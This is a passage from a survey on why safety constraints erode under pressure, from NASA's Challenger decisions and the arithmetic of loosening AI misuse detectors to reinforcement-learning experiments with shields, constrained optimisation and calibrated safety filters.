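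The Challenger engineers made a similar mistake. The night before the launch, they based their argument on the temperatures of flights with damaged O-rings. Damage had occurred in both cool and warm weather, so the link with cold looked weak. Including the undamaged flights, which had all launched in milder weather, would have made the link much clearer. Cherry uses the case in *Challenger* to teach statistics students about judging a trend from part of the data, and The Systems Thinker uses it to warn against studying only failures. Researchers who study only organisations that had accidents risk making the same mistake. Vaughan found the words "acceptable risk" on charts for components throughout the shuttle, but most of those components never destroyed a shuttle, so accepting a known flaw did not by itself predict disaster well.

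But the charge does not refute Vaughan's account. Most of her documents date from before the accident, and they contradicted the explanation she had expected to confirm. Columbia supports her theory less than it seems to, because the investigators already knew the theory. Vaughan explains in *NASA Revisited* that she joined the investigation board's staff and wrote a chapter of its report.

Vaughan later looked for an organisation that had faced pressure like NASA's without a similar disaster. In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (2024), she compares NASA with US air traffic control, which was also short of money and driven by schedules. She credits its better record partly to controllers' freedom to disagree openly and to their legal right, since the 1990s, to help design new technology. When a new control room near Boston worked badly, controllers and managers redesigned it together.

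This comparison is a better answer to the objection than another accident would be, but it doesn't settle the matter because the two organisations differ in too many ways. Controllers handle standard aircraft and see the results of their decisions within minutes, many times a day, while NASA was flying an experimental vehicle. And in January 2025, after her article appeared, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's National Airport, killing 67 people.

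A different weakness of Rasmussen's model is that it can explain either a shrinking or a recovering margin after the fact, because it includes both forces that shrink margins and forces that restore them. To test it, researchers would have to measure those forces first and then predict which way the margin will move.

### Visible costs and invisible benefits

Arithmetic alone explains part of the pressure to loosen safety constraints. As the earlier table of detectors showed, most alarms are false when dangerous requests are rare, and the share of false alarms rises as those requests become rarer. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It stops 95 harmful requests but blocks 9,999 harmless ones, or about 105 for every correct catch.

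The users who made those 9,999 requests know at once that something went wrong, and some will complain or leave. The 95 catches produce no such evidence. A developer who reads all 95 cannot tell which would have led to harm, because the detector stopped them before any harm could occur. Rasmussen's rule for risk management that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel" applies here, because the developer can see the complaints but not the harm prevented.

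Suppose the developer loosens the detector so that it blocks 5,000 harmless requests instead of 10,000, but catches 85 harmful ones instead of 95. The number of misses triples, from 5 to 15. If one miss in a hundred leads to an injury that somebody traces to the model, the chance of at least one such injury rises from about 5% to 14%. So 86% of the time, the developer will see half as many false alarms and no injuries, and will probably conclude that the change was good.

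A developer can correct much of this imbalance by testing the detector on requests already known to be harmful. With 1,000 of them, the difference between a 5% and a 15% miss rate is obvious. But the test only measures how well the detector catches the kinds of requests it includes, and people who want to misuse a model will look for requests that the developer did not think of.

### How little a clean record proves

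Rare failures are also hard to measure. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 requires 29,956 trials with no failures. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000. A detector that wrongly blocks 5% of harmless requests has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in the first 59. After 400 harmless requests, it will have blocked about 20, enough to estimate its false positive rate at roughly 3% to 8%. The developer can estimate how often the detector blocks harmless requests in an afternoon, but may need months or years to learn whether the system is safe enough without it.

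NASA had far fewer trials than that. Vaughan's *System Effects* reports that the agency declared the shuttle operational after its fourth flight, and that 24 successful launches before Challenger strengthened its confidence. By the formula above, four successes rule out only loss rates above 53%, and 24 rule out only rates above 12%. Engineers also had evidence from ground tests and calculations. The formula assumes that conditions stay the same, but none of the 24 launches had taken place in weather as cold as Challenger's.

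In *Challenger*, Starbuck and Milliken (1988) describe how each success makes the next one seem more likely, so engineers and managers trim safety margins a little more. Starbuck and Milliken call this fine-tuning and argue that it lowers the chance of success until something serious fails.

Rasmussen notes that designers cannot wait to learn from the rarest and worst accidents, so they rely on several independent defences and test each one separately. Suppose two defences must each fail at most once in 100 trials. About 300 trials without a failure can establish that limit for each defence, and if the defences fail independently, they will fail together at most once in 10,000 trials. Testing them separately therefore takes about 600 trials instead of the roughly 30,000 needed to test them together. But the calculation depends on independence, and the pressure that Rasmussen describes acts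 on every defence at the same time. If a company cuts the budgets for both, the combined failure rate may be far higher than calculated.

### When a rival loosens first

Competition adds a reason to loosen even for a developer who understands all this. Suppose two developers share a market worth 100 units of profit equally, and both have strict filters. If only one of them loosens, it takes 10 units of business from the other. Loosening also causes expected harm worth 15 units, of which the developer bears 3 and the public 12. The developer's profit, in these invented units, depends on both choices:

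| | Rival stays strict | Rival loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stays strict | 50 | 40 |
| Developer loosens | 57 | 47 |

Each competitor earns 7 units more by loosening, whatever its rival does. But if both loosen, each earns 47 units instead of the 50 it would earn if both stayed strict, and the public bears 24 units of harm. Neither can improve this outcome by tightening alone.

The effect of competition depends on which errors customers notice. If a bank worries more about misuse than about refusals, a strict filter may win its business, and competition then favours caution. Competition favours loosening when buyers experience a filter's false positives themselves but the misuse it fails to catch harms other people.

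Rasmussen, in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, argues that competition forces managers to keep adapting and optimising, so they need visible indicators of where safe conditions end. In his 1997 paper, he adds that competition can weaken the bodies meant to resist it. He writes that it neutralised insurers and national authorities in the depressed shipping market of the 1980s, while shipowners influenced the societies that classify ships. He based this on studies of tanker and ferry accidents, so it is open to the same charge of hindsight. Later sections examine AI developers' own records, including that of Fable 5, for evidence of whether they behave this way.

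### What tightens constraints again

Liability changes the payoffs in the table. If each developer had to pay for all 15 units of harm that its loosening causes, it would earn 45 or 35 units by loosening, compared with 50 or 40 by staying strict. Any liability above 10 units would make loosening less profitable than staying strict. Liability works only if somebody can trace the harm to the developer and the developer can afford to pay, which is least likely for rare disasters. A rule that binds both developers would also keep them at 50 units each, if somebody enforces it.

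Regulators, however, are often slow and depend on others for information. Rasmussen reports that US agencies typically needed six to ten years to write detailed safety rules, while the technology moved on. The delay encouraged the use of a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards, which leaves the details to companies. NASA's outside safety panel was independent, but it inspected infrequently and heard only about problems that NASA's engineers had already classed as serious.

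Accidents have the most immediate effect. After Challenger, NASA replaced managers, recorded all anomalies in a common system and brought astronauts into launch decisions. It also hired more safety staff, but budget cuts later reversed this, and the cuts became easier to justify as successful flights accumulated. UT Austin's *Study examines why organizations repeat big mistakes* (2016) describes a similar cycle in research by Francisco Polidoro. A serious error pushes a firm towards safety and away from efficiency and innovation, but the effect weakens over time and those priorities return.

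Forgetting and budget cuts can produce the same decline, and Vaughan says it is impossible to know how much of NASA's was due to forgetting. Not every lesson fades. Rasmussen describes how aircraft, trains and hotels became safer because designers improved them after each major accident. Tighter safety constraints may last longer when engineers build them into the equipment, because a fire door keeps working after people have forgotten the fire, while an inspection programme needs money every year.

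NASA also sometimes became more cautious without first having an accident. It stopped launches, in some cases for months, to deal with faulty wiring and cracked parts that could clearly have destroyed a shuttle. This counts against the claims that schedule pressure always overrides safety concerns and that fine-tuning continues until something breaks. It fits Vaughan's view that people normalise warnings when they are ambiguous.

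### Predictions that could fail

Margins can shrink under all these explanations, so one more example of a shrinking margin does little to distinguish between them. The explanations differ in when they predict margins will shrink and what reasons they predict people will give.

| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen's drift | Margins shrink fastest where caution costs most, and people use up any margin that engineers add | Margins hold for years under strong cost pressure with little effort to defend them |
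| Normalization of deviance | Reviewers justify each new limit by the last deviation they accepted | Reviewers regularly return to the original design limit after a near miss |
| Uneven feedback | Limits follow complaints, and developers who measure misses loosen less | Measuring misses makes no difference |
| Competition | Developers loosen soon after a rival offers a less restricted product | Developers without rivals loosen just as soon |
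| Accident cycle | Limits tighten after a serious accident and loosen as years pass without another | Limits stay tight regardless of the time since the accident |

To check these predictions, researchers need records of limits and the reasons for changing them, including from organisations that never had an accident. *Back to the future* (2018), a review of accident models, looked for shared principles that could support prediction and noted that no model is universally accepted. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, points out that software architecture changes so often that a monitoring model can be out of date before the rare failure it was meant to predict occurs.

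## Experiments with simulated agents and robots

In a simulation, researchers can train the same agent under a strict limit and a loose one and compare the results, which records of real decisions rarely allow. These experiments measure the losses that theory predicts, though in some the constraint improved performance.

### Shields that allow some risk

A *shield* is a safety filter that engineers compute from a model with a finite number of states. It lists the actions the agent may take in each state. Early shields allowed only actions that could never lead to failure, but when outcomes depend partly on chance, there may be no such action. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) therefore lets the agent take some risks.

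For each action a, their method calculates r(a), the lowest probability of failure over the next ten steps that the agent can still achieve after taking a. If r* is the lowest of these probabilities among the available actions, the shield allows a when

δ · r(a) ≤ r*

The setting δ ranges from 0 to 1. At 1 the shield allows only the safest action, and at 0 it blocks nothing. Suppose a forklift must choose a corridor, and the safest one carries a 2% risk of collision. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows corridors with a risk of up to 4%, and with δ = 0.1, up to 20%. The shield always allows the safest corridor, so the forklift never gets stuck. But the rule becomes very strict if one corridor is perfectly safe, because r* is then zero and any δ above zero blocks every corridor with any risk, even one in a million.

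Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on a simple program that learned to play the arcade game Pac-Man over 300 training games. The program gained 10 points for each dot it collected and lost 500 if a ghost caught it. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won from 4% to 84% and the average score from −360 to 535. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the program never won with or without the shield, but the shield raised its average score from −129 to 340. The shield looked ten steps ahead, which was not enough to keep several ghosts from surrounding the player.

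One experiment in a simulated warehouse varied how much of the floor the shield covered. Without a shield, a forklift completed its deliveries in 16% of runs. This rose to 31% with a shield at the two crossings nearest the exit, and to 71% with a shield at the nearest eight. Covering more than eight crossings made little difference.

The constraint helped here because a collision was the main way to lose points. Without a shield, the programs also failed so often that there was little performance for a shield to reduce. Jansen and colleagues did not compare different values of δ, so their results show that having a shield helped but don't measure how much a strict one would reduce performance.

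### When caution keeps an agent from its goal

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) compares a strict shield with a permissive one in a two-player version of the game Snake, in which each snake tries to eat all the apples of its own colour before its opponent does. The shield estimated the risk of a collision over the next 15 steps and blocked any move whose risk exceeded a fixed threshold. If every move exceeded the threshold, it allowed the safest one.

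Agents trained for 270,000 steps with the shield's threshold at 1% or 50% earned higher rewards during training than agents without a shield, but those under the 1% threshold did slightly worse than those under the 50% one. The 1% shield kept a snake away from any apple that carried a slight risk of collision, which gave the opponent time to finish first.

A shield can also be too strict because its model is coarse. Könighofer and colleagues explain that engineers often simplify the model of a large environment to make the calculation possible, and the shield may then block safe actions. Their own shield avoids much of this by analysing only the situations the snake could soon reach while it travels to the next crossing. This refines the constraint by making the shield more precise. The shield could look 17 steps ahead in under a second, whereas Jansen and colleagues had needed about six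 hours to prepare a ten-step shield for their largest maze because they calculated it for every situation in advance.

Some goals are hard to reach without taking a risk. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) studied agents that cannot see exactly where they are. Their shield tracks every state the agent might be in and allows an action only if the agent can still avoid failure from all the states that could follow. It uses no probabilities, so it treats unlikely accidents the same as likely ones.

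In one task, a rover must cross a small grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of fuel. It receives only noisy information about its position and battery level. Whenever bad luck might leave the rover stranded, the shield makes it go back and recharge, so it may need several attempts to get across. An agent without a shield took the risk and often reached the goal in under 13 steps. In very short episodes, it did better than the shielded agent, which ran out of time. This advantage disappeared in longer episodes, because the shielded rover eventually got lucky enough to cross safely. The same safety rule therefore gave an agent reason to break it only when the deadline was short.

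In another task, an agent had to reach an exit without meeting a faster robot. The shield made little difference to the trained agent's reward. It often left the agent's choices unrestricted, and most of the collisions it prevented were very unlikely. In a maze with hidden traps, however, the shield greatly sped up learning. An agent choosing moves at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield but reached the exit after about 47 steps with one. The shielded learner therefore had successful runs to learn from from the start, while the unshielded learner mostly crashed.

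### Removing the shield after training

An agent that trains with a shield may come to depend on it. Könighofer and colleagues trained snakes for a riskier style of play, in which a snake wins by cutting off its opponent. They then tested each trained policy in 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a shield set to the 1% threshold.

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
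| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| 1% threshold | 698 | 906 |
| 1% threshold, with a penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |
| 50% threshold, with a penalty for each blocked action | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, the differences between the policies were small enough to be due to chance. When the shield was removed, the agent trained under the plain 1% shield won 208 fewer games, while the agent trained without a shield won only 43 fewer. The shield had blocked dangerous moves during training, so the first agent had never learned what was wrong with them. Penalties for blocked moves helped only partly, perhaps because an agent learns less from a penalty for a move that might lead to a crash several steps later than from the crash itself.

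In the earlier drone experiment, a heavy penalty for corrections produced a policy that scored the same with or without its filter. Carr and colleagues got a similar result by phasing out the shield during training. Over 5,000 training episodes on six tasks, agents that never had a shield broke the safety rules an average of 3,153 times during learning and 1,023 times afterwards. When the researchers switched the shield off suddenly after 1,000 episodes, the counts were 1,867 and 502. When they applied it less and less often, the counts were 27 and 5. Agents that kept the shield had no violations.

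Even when their shield was removed suddenly, Carr's agents were safer than agents that had never had one. The result in Snake was the opposite. One reason is that Carr's agents kept learning after the shield was gone. Another is that their tasks were so hard that agents without a shield often failed to learn a good policy. In both studies, though, an operator who switches off a shield because the agent now behaves well is relying on behaviour that the shield partly produced.

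### Raising the penalty for unsafe behaviour

The shield experiments compare only a few settings. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) tested a wider range in *HASARD*, using six tasks built on the video game Doom, where agents act on what they see on the screen. They used a standard learning algorithm, subtracted a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward, and varied the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 2. They trained agents for 500 million steps and repeated each experiment five times.

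The table gives the average reward for three of the tasks, with the average cost of unsafe behaviour in brackets. In *Remedy Rush*, the agent collects health items among harmful ones. In *Collateral Damage*, it fires rockets at moving targets near bystanders. In *Precipice Plunge*, it climbs down a cave, and long falls injure it.

| Penalty weight | Remedy Rush | Collateral Damage | Precipice Plunge |
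|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.9 (50.5) | 109.6 (41.3) | 609.7 (408.4) |
| 0.5 | 57.0 (23.1) | 86.7 (33.2) | 441.6 (399.1) |
| 1.0 | 18.3 (6.0) | 64.8 (24.6) | 196.9 (2.3) |
| 2.0 | 0.0 (0.03) | 30.4 (8.6) | 203.5 (1.2) |

In *Remedy Rush*, the agent gave up more reward for each unit of cost it avoided as the penalty rose. It gave up about 1.4 points per unit at the first increase in the penalty, 2.3 at the second, and 3.1 at the last. At the highest penalty, the agent avoided harmful items by collecting almost nothing. These figures are rough shadow prices, and they suggest that loosening a constraint slightly gains the most reward when the constraint is already tight.

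*Precipice Plunge* follows a different pattern. When the penalty weight rose from 0.5 to 1, the cost fell by more than 99%, probably because the agent stopped leaping and took the staircase. Doubling the weight again did not reduce the reward. Once an agent has found a safe route, a stricter limit may not reduce its reward.

Tomilin and colleagues also set explicit budgets for unsafe behaviour and used the Lagrangian method to adjust the penalty. Tighter budgets lowered the reward, though in some tasks the drop was much larger or smaller than the change in the budget would suggest.

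The learning method also greatly affected how much reward the agent gave up for safety. In the main experiments, whose scores are not comparable with those in the table, an agent that ignored safety earned a reward of 243 in *Precipice Plunge*, with a safety cost of 476. The Lagrangian method reduced the cost to 45 but also lowered the reward by about 40%, to 147. A variant that adjusts the penalty more smoothly kept the cost at 44 and earned 232, about 5% less than the agent that ignored safety.

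Reward fell most when Tomilin and colleagues allowed no unsafe behaviour at all, so that a violation ended the episode or wiped out most of the agent's progress. The Lagrangian agent's reward fell to between 0.01 and 1.15 in five of the six tasks, even though they had designed every task so that an agent could always avoid unsafe behaviour. The agents became too cautious to explore and never found safe policies that earned high rewards. The exception was *Precipice Plunge*, where the agent learned to reach the bottom without falling and earned 194. An agent that ignored safety earned 38, because its first leap ended the episode.

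More gradual training recovered some of the lost reward under an ordinary budget. An agent that trained only on the hardest version of *Remedy Rush* earned a reward of 6.7. With the same total amount of training and the same cost budget, an agent that started on easier versions earned 18.8 on the hardest one, though its cost was 4.9 rather than 3.9.

### Training towards zero violations

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) offers an explanation for why strict training can make an agent useless. The paper examines constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a standard method that ignores the reward whenever the policy exceeds its limit on violations and makes whatever small change reduces violations most. Suppose a robot earns its reward in a narrow aisle, where it sometimes hits a shelf. It can reduce collisions by driving more carefully or by entering the aisle less often. If staying out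 reduces collisions faster, CPO pushes the policy that way every time, and the robot ends up avoiding an aisle it could have learned to use safely.

Their own method, SB-TRPO, still aims for zero violations, but each update has to achieve only a fixed fraction, normally 75%, of the largest reduction in violations available at that point. It uses the remaining freedom to improve the reward. For problems with a finite number of states, they prove that if a policy with zero violations exists, an idealised version of the method ends up with one that earns the highest reward possible without violations.

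Researchers compared SB-TRPO with ten existing methods on seven simulated robot tasks, with five training runs each. In *Car Circle*, a car earns reward for circling quickly inside a boundary, and in *Point Goal*, a simple robot drives to a target among hazards. They measured the share of episodes without a violation, and a "safe reward" that counts an episode's reward as zero if the episode contains a violation. They also retrained some of the existing methods with a cost limit of 15 per episode instead of zero.

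| Method and cost limit | Car Circle: safe reward | Car Circle: episodes without violation | Point Goal: safe reward | Point Goal: episodes without violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, zero | 0.96 | 99% | −1.3 | 86% |
| CPO, 15 | 8.3 | 54% | 0.29 | 69% |
| SB-TRPO, aims for zero | 7.5 | 99% | 1.6 | 68% |

Under the strict limit in *Car Circle*, CPO's car moved back and forth near the centre of the circle. Loosening the limit made the car useful but unsafe in almost half of its episodes. SB-TRPO gained nearly as much safe reward without the extra violations, so the poor result under the strict limit came from the training method rather than the limit.

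The results on *Point Goal* are less encouraging. SB-TRPO earned more reward than CPO with the zero limit, but it had a violation in 32% of episodes, compared with 14% for CPO. It also earned more than CPO with the looser limit and was about as unsafe. Part of SB-TRPO's gain on this task came from violating the constraint more often, even though its stated target was still zero.

Wagner and colleagues conclude that on the easier tasks, a higher limit made the existing methods less safe "without substantially improving rewards". Their *Car Circle* results for CPO contradict this. The safe reward understates the incentive to loosen the limit, because it excludes what the car achieves in episodes with a violation. The conclusion fits the *Swimmer Velocity* task better, where a swimming robot must stay under a set speed. With the higher limit, CPO exceeded that speed in almost every episode,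 so it earned almost no safe reward.

Small changes to SB-TRPO's required fraction could also have large effects. In a version of the method that uses a second network to estimate future rewards, raising the fraction from 75% to 80% increased the share of *Point Goal* episodes without a violation from 51% to 69%, but lowered the safe reward from 5.0 to 1.7.

No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, where SB-TRPO avoided violations in only 66% to 79% of episodes. Wagner and colleagues therefore recommend adding other safeguards when the agent is in use. A filter like Oh and colleagues' could be one of them.

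### Who sets the limit

In all these studies, the researchers choose the limits, and performance influences the choice. Tomilin and colleagues chose their default budgets by experiment to make the tasks difficult but leave some margin for error. Wagner and colleagues object to limits above zero in tasks where a violation would be catastrophic. They argue that using such a limit confuses what the system must achieve with a setting that researchers can tune, and explicitly permits some unsafe behaviour.

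Jansen and colleagues come closest to simulating pressure on a constraint. When their agent stops making progress, their method lowers δ so that the shield allows riskier actions, then restores the old value once progress resumes. This is loosening because the trigger is poor performance, not new information about the risk. They used this rule in their experiments but did not test the same shield without it, so their results do not show how many extra collisions the rule caused.

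The designers wrote that rule in advance, including the return to the stricter setting. None of the experiments includes a developer who sees a disappointing result, hears complaints from customers and decides whether to change the limit. Researchers can use the experiments to estimate how much performance that developer would gain by loosening the limit, but not how likely the developer is to loosen it or to tighten it again.

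## Methods tested for widening a safe region

Some filters can permit more without new evidence. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) build a barrier-function filter around a region already proved safe. One setting, like α in the earlier formula, controls how fast the machine may approach the region's edge. The safety proof holds for every permitted value, provided the model of the machine is right, so raising the setting loosens the filter without invalidating the proof. A higher setting also removes the early, gentle corrections that help when sensors are noisy or actuators are slow.

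However, the region itself stays the same size. To enlarge it, engineers need evidence about behaviour they have not yet approved, and must collect that evidence without causing the accidents the constraint is meant to prevent.

### Growing outwards from a safe start

SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, tests only settings that earlier tests have shown to be safe. Suppose engineers want to raise the speed at which a robot approaches a wall. The robot starts braking 2 metres away and must stop with at least 50 centimetres to spare. The engineers know that 1.5 m/s is safe, and they are confident that each extra 0.1 m/s costs at most 20 centimetres of clearance. SafeOpt then repeats four steps:

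1. It runs the robot at an approved speed and measures the clearance.
2. It updates a statistical model that gives a confidence interval for the clearance at each speed.
3. It takes the lower end of each interval, works out which neighbouring speeds must also leave 50 centimetres, and approves them.
4. Among the approved speeds that might be the best, or might lead to further approvals, it picks the one with the widest interval to test next.

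If the trials at 1.5 m/s give an interval of 1.3 to 1.5 metres, the lower end is 80 centimetres above the requirement. SafeOpt can therefore approve speeds up to 0.4 m/s faster, which raises the limit to 1.9 m/s. Trials at 1.9 m/s might give 1.0 to 1.2 metres, which extends the range to 2.15 m/s. The steps get shorter as the clearance shrinks. With brakes that deliver 2 m/s², the true limit is 2.45 m/s, but with intervals of plus or minus 10 centimetres, the range stops growing near 2.37 m/s until more trials narrow them. SafeOpt refines the constraint because it bases each extension on a measurement.

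SafeOpt needs a safe starting point, a direct measurement of safety from every trial, and a correct limit on how quickly safety can change from one setting to the next. If clearance falls faster than the engineers assumed, SafeOpt can classify a dangerous speed as safe. Engineers can guard against this by assuming a very steep fall, but the safe range then grows slowly.

SafeOpt can also miss safe settings that lie beyond unsafe ones. Suppose the robot's load sways at about 2 m/s and spoils the braking, but stays steady at 2.2 m/s. SafeOpt will never classify 2.2 m/s as safe, because it cannot reach that speed through neighbouring safe speeds. Wendl, As and colleagues (*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, 2026) add that methods of this family handle only a few parameters and usually don't account for how one action changes the situation for the next.

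### Keeping a cautious policy in reserve

The method that Wendl and colleagues propose, SOOPER, starts from a whole policy that is safe but slow, which engineers can train in a simulator or on old data. A new policy drives the machine and hands control to the cautious one when the risk gets too high. Before each action, SOOPER checks whether

cost so far + forecast cost if the cautious policy takes over + λ × uncertainty < budget

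The cautious policy takes over when the cost so far, plus the forecast of further cost, plus λ times the uncertainty, exceeds the budget (leaving out the discounting of later costs). The forecast comes from several neural networks trained to predict how the robot moves, and the uncertainty is how much they disagree. Suppose the budget is 10, the robot has used 3, the forecast is 4, and λ is 8. If the uncertainty is 0.5, the total is 11 and the cautious policy takes over. If more driving reduces the uncertainty to 0.2, the total is 8.6 and the new policy stays in control. The robot can do more under the same budget because the model has improved.

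The new policy trains inside the learned model, where crashes do no harm. A training run ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over, and the new policy's reward for the remainder is only a low estimate of what the cautious policy would have earned. The new policy therefore learns to avoid handovers when it can do better. It also receives a bonus for visiting states where the networks disagree, which provides the data SOOPER needs to allow more actions.

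Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's policy stays within the budget. The proof assumes that the uncertainty estimates are correct and that the cautious policy meets the budget under every model consistent with the engineers' initial knowledge. The budget limits expected cost, so individual runs may still end in a collision.

One test of SOOPER used a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Hitting a tyre counted against a safety budget, by an amount that rose with the car's kinetic energy. Starting from a policy trained in a simulator, the car roughly doubled its reward and stayed within the budget throughout learning, on average over five repetitions. A second experiment, which started from a policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving, also succeeded. Tests on a real car are much better evidence than another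 simulation, but this car drove only one short course.

The weight λ sets how pessimistic SOOPER is. In a simulated task of swinging up a pole on a cart, raising λ kept costs within the budget more reliably, and lowering it gave higher rewards. Lowering λ loosens the constraint, unlike collecting driving data, which refines it.

### Shields that learn the odds

Computing a shield usually requires knowing the probability of every outcome. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that engineers know which outcomes are possible after each action, but not how likely they are. Their program counts how often each outcome occurs during training and calculates a range for its probability. Suppose an action has a 10–30% chance of leading to disaster, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield uses the upper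 figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it. If more data narrow the range to 12–16%, the cautious shield allows the action too.

A cautious shield blocks actions that little is known about as well as actions known to be risky. Because a blocked action produces no data, the shield can block a safe action forever. Brorholt and colleagues address this by choosing 5% of moves at random from all actions, including blocked ones. In two of their five simulated tasks, an agent without these unprotected moves missed better routes. The random moves make the shield more precise, but they leave the agent less protected while it learns.

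In one task, an agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well and must not fall in. Over 100 runs, an agent whose shield used the true probabilities earned an average reward of 19.9 and had an accident in 4.5% of episodes. An agent with an adaptive shield had a similar accident rate, 3.9%, but earned less than half as much reward, 8.3. An agent without a shield earned 30.4 and had an accident in 99.2% of episodes.

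Caution about unfamiliar actions did not always make the agent safer. In a task where one aircraft must avoid another, cautious shields sometimes kept the agent on the first tolerable route it found, because less familiar routes looked worse. Recomputing the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 raised the final accident rate from 7.0% to 12.9%, perhaps for the same reason.

Brorholt and colleagues also varied the shield's lookahead, the number of future steps it covers. Changing the lookahead loosens or tightens the shield without new data. In one task, the agent could take a safe road or a more rewarding road that was slightly risky at each of 100 steps. With a lookahead of at most 75 steps, the shield let the agent take the risky road, and the agent earned a reward of 9.6 and had an accident in 40.1% of episodes. With a lookahead of 100 steps, the agent earned 5.1 and had no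 accidents.

### Setting a threshold from known failures

*Conformal calibration* sets the threshold on a filter's danger score using examples that the filter should have caught.

Suppose engineers have 99 scenes they know are unsafe. They rank the danger scores from lowest to highest and block every score at or above the fifth lowest. If a new unsafe scene comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The filter misses the scene only if its score is among the lowest five, so the chance of a miss is at most 5%. Using the tenth lowest score instead lets more scenes through and raises that limit to 10%.

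This method works even with a poor danger score, but the filter must then block many safe scenes to reach the same miss rate. Moving from the fifth score to the tenth loosens the filter and raises the miss rate by a known amount. Blocking fewer safe scenes without raising the miss rate requires a better score, which might come from a second classifier that checks what the first one flags, or from information about who is asking.

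The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 scenes that the engineers might have collected. For one particular set, the true miss rate will usually be between about 2% and 10%. The number of scenes also limits how low an average miss rate the engineers can guarantee. With 99 scenes, the lowest is 1%, which requires blocking everything at or above the lowest score. Guaranteeing 0.1% would take 999 known failures, and nobody has that many for the worst kinds of accident.

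*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to set how cautious a robot arm is when it sweeps small objects across a table. A user shows the system a picture of an outcome to avoid, such as objects lying in a certain area, and the filter scores how closely its predicted scene resembles the picture. The researchers calibrated the threshold on pairs of images that people would count as showing the same failure. They replayed 15 sweeping motions at a permitted miss rate of 1% and again at 10%. The arm kept the objects out of the forbidden area at both rates, and stopped them further away from it at 1%. An operator can change the rate without retraining the filter.

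But the guarantee covers only the resemblance score. The filter must also predict where a motion will lead and find a way to avoid a failure, and neither step is calibrated. In a simulated driving task, Agrawal and colleagues calibrated the score to a miss rate of 0.5% and added a small margin. The car still entered the forbidden area in 7.6% of runs that started where a safe route existed.

### Why calibrated margins failed on new policies

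Conformal calibration assumes that future scenes resemble the calibration scenes, but changing the filter can make this assumption false. If engineers calibrate a robot's filter while the robot drives slowly and then use the result to let it drive faster, the robot will meet situations it never met at low speed.

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often a safety filter's margin covered its model's prediction errors. The filter uses a *Koopman model*, which represents a machine's state using more numbers than the physical state contains, chosen so that a linear equation roughly predicts their next values. The filter uses the prediction to keep a barrier function positive, and adds the margin to allow for the model's errors. Kushwaha and Biron set the margin to cover 95% of the errors on test data from the policy that had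 collected the training data. On new episodes with that policy, it covered 94% to 96%.

Coverage fell sharply for the policies that reinforcement learning then produced. Median coverage was 31% for a simulated drone following a path in three dimensions. The worst case for any drone was 3%, and for a simulated running robot it was close to zero. The further a policy's actions were from those of the original policy, the worse the margin covered its errors.

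The cause was the way they had collected the data. A trained policy had flown the drone with only slight randomness, so only about 3% of the variation in its commands was independent of the drone's state. A model cannot separate the effect of the motors from the effect of the drone's state using such data. The model's estimates of how strongly the four motors pushed the drone upwards were wrong by 37%, 352%, 92% and −238%, so it had one motor pushing the wrong way. The calibration test did not reveal these errors because the test data had the same flaw.

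Kushwaha and Biron tried two fixes on the drones. Recalculating the margin from a new policy's own flights restored coverage, but the margin became 5 to 13 times larger, and the motors could hardly satisfy it for some limits. Collecting the original data again with much more random variation worked better. On the three-dimensional drone, coverage for the policies furthest from the original rose from 17–52% to 83–98%. On a simpler two-dimensional drone, the margins also shrank. This is the clearest form of refining, since better data gave the drone both more room and more protection.

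With more varied data, median coverage rose only to 64% and 53% for two simulated robots that walk or run on legs, apparently because the model describes contact with the ground poorly. For these robots, the filter had to keep adjusting its margin to the errors observed during training. With the margin fixed at its calibrated value, the walking robot earned 22% more reward but broke its speed limit in 31.9% of steps instead of 2.4%.

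An earlier version of this study, from May 2026, claimed that the calibrated margin predicted how well the filter would work. Kushwaha and Biron audited the study, repeated every experiment and withdrew the claim.

### Testing the finished controller

Kushwaha and Biron replace the calibrated margin's guarantee with a certificate based on testing the finished controller. They freeze the policy and the filter, set the acceptable risk at an unsafe event in 5% of episodes, and list in advance the margins to test, from eight times the calibrated one down to none. They run 300 new episodes at each margin, starting with the largest. A margin passes if at most 8 episodes are unsafe. They stop at the first failure and use the last margin that passed.

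This procedure has at most a 5% chance of approving a margin whose risk is above 5%. It can make that mistake only if it passes the first margin on the list whose risk is too high, and a margin that risky has at most a 5% chance of passing. This holds even if the model is completely wrong. The procedure also avoids the circularity of calibration, because it tests each margin in the situations that arise when that margin is used.

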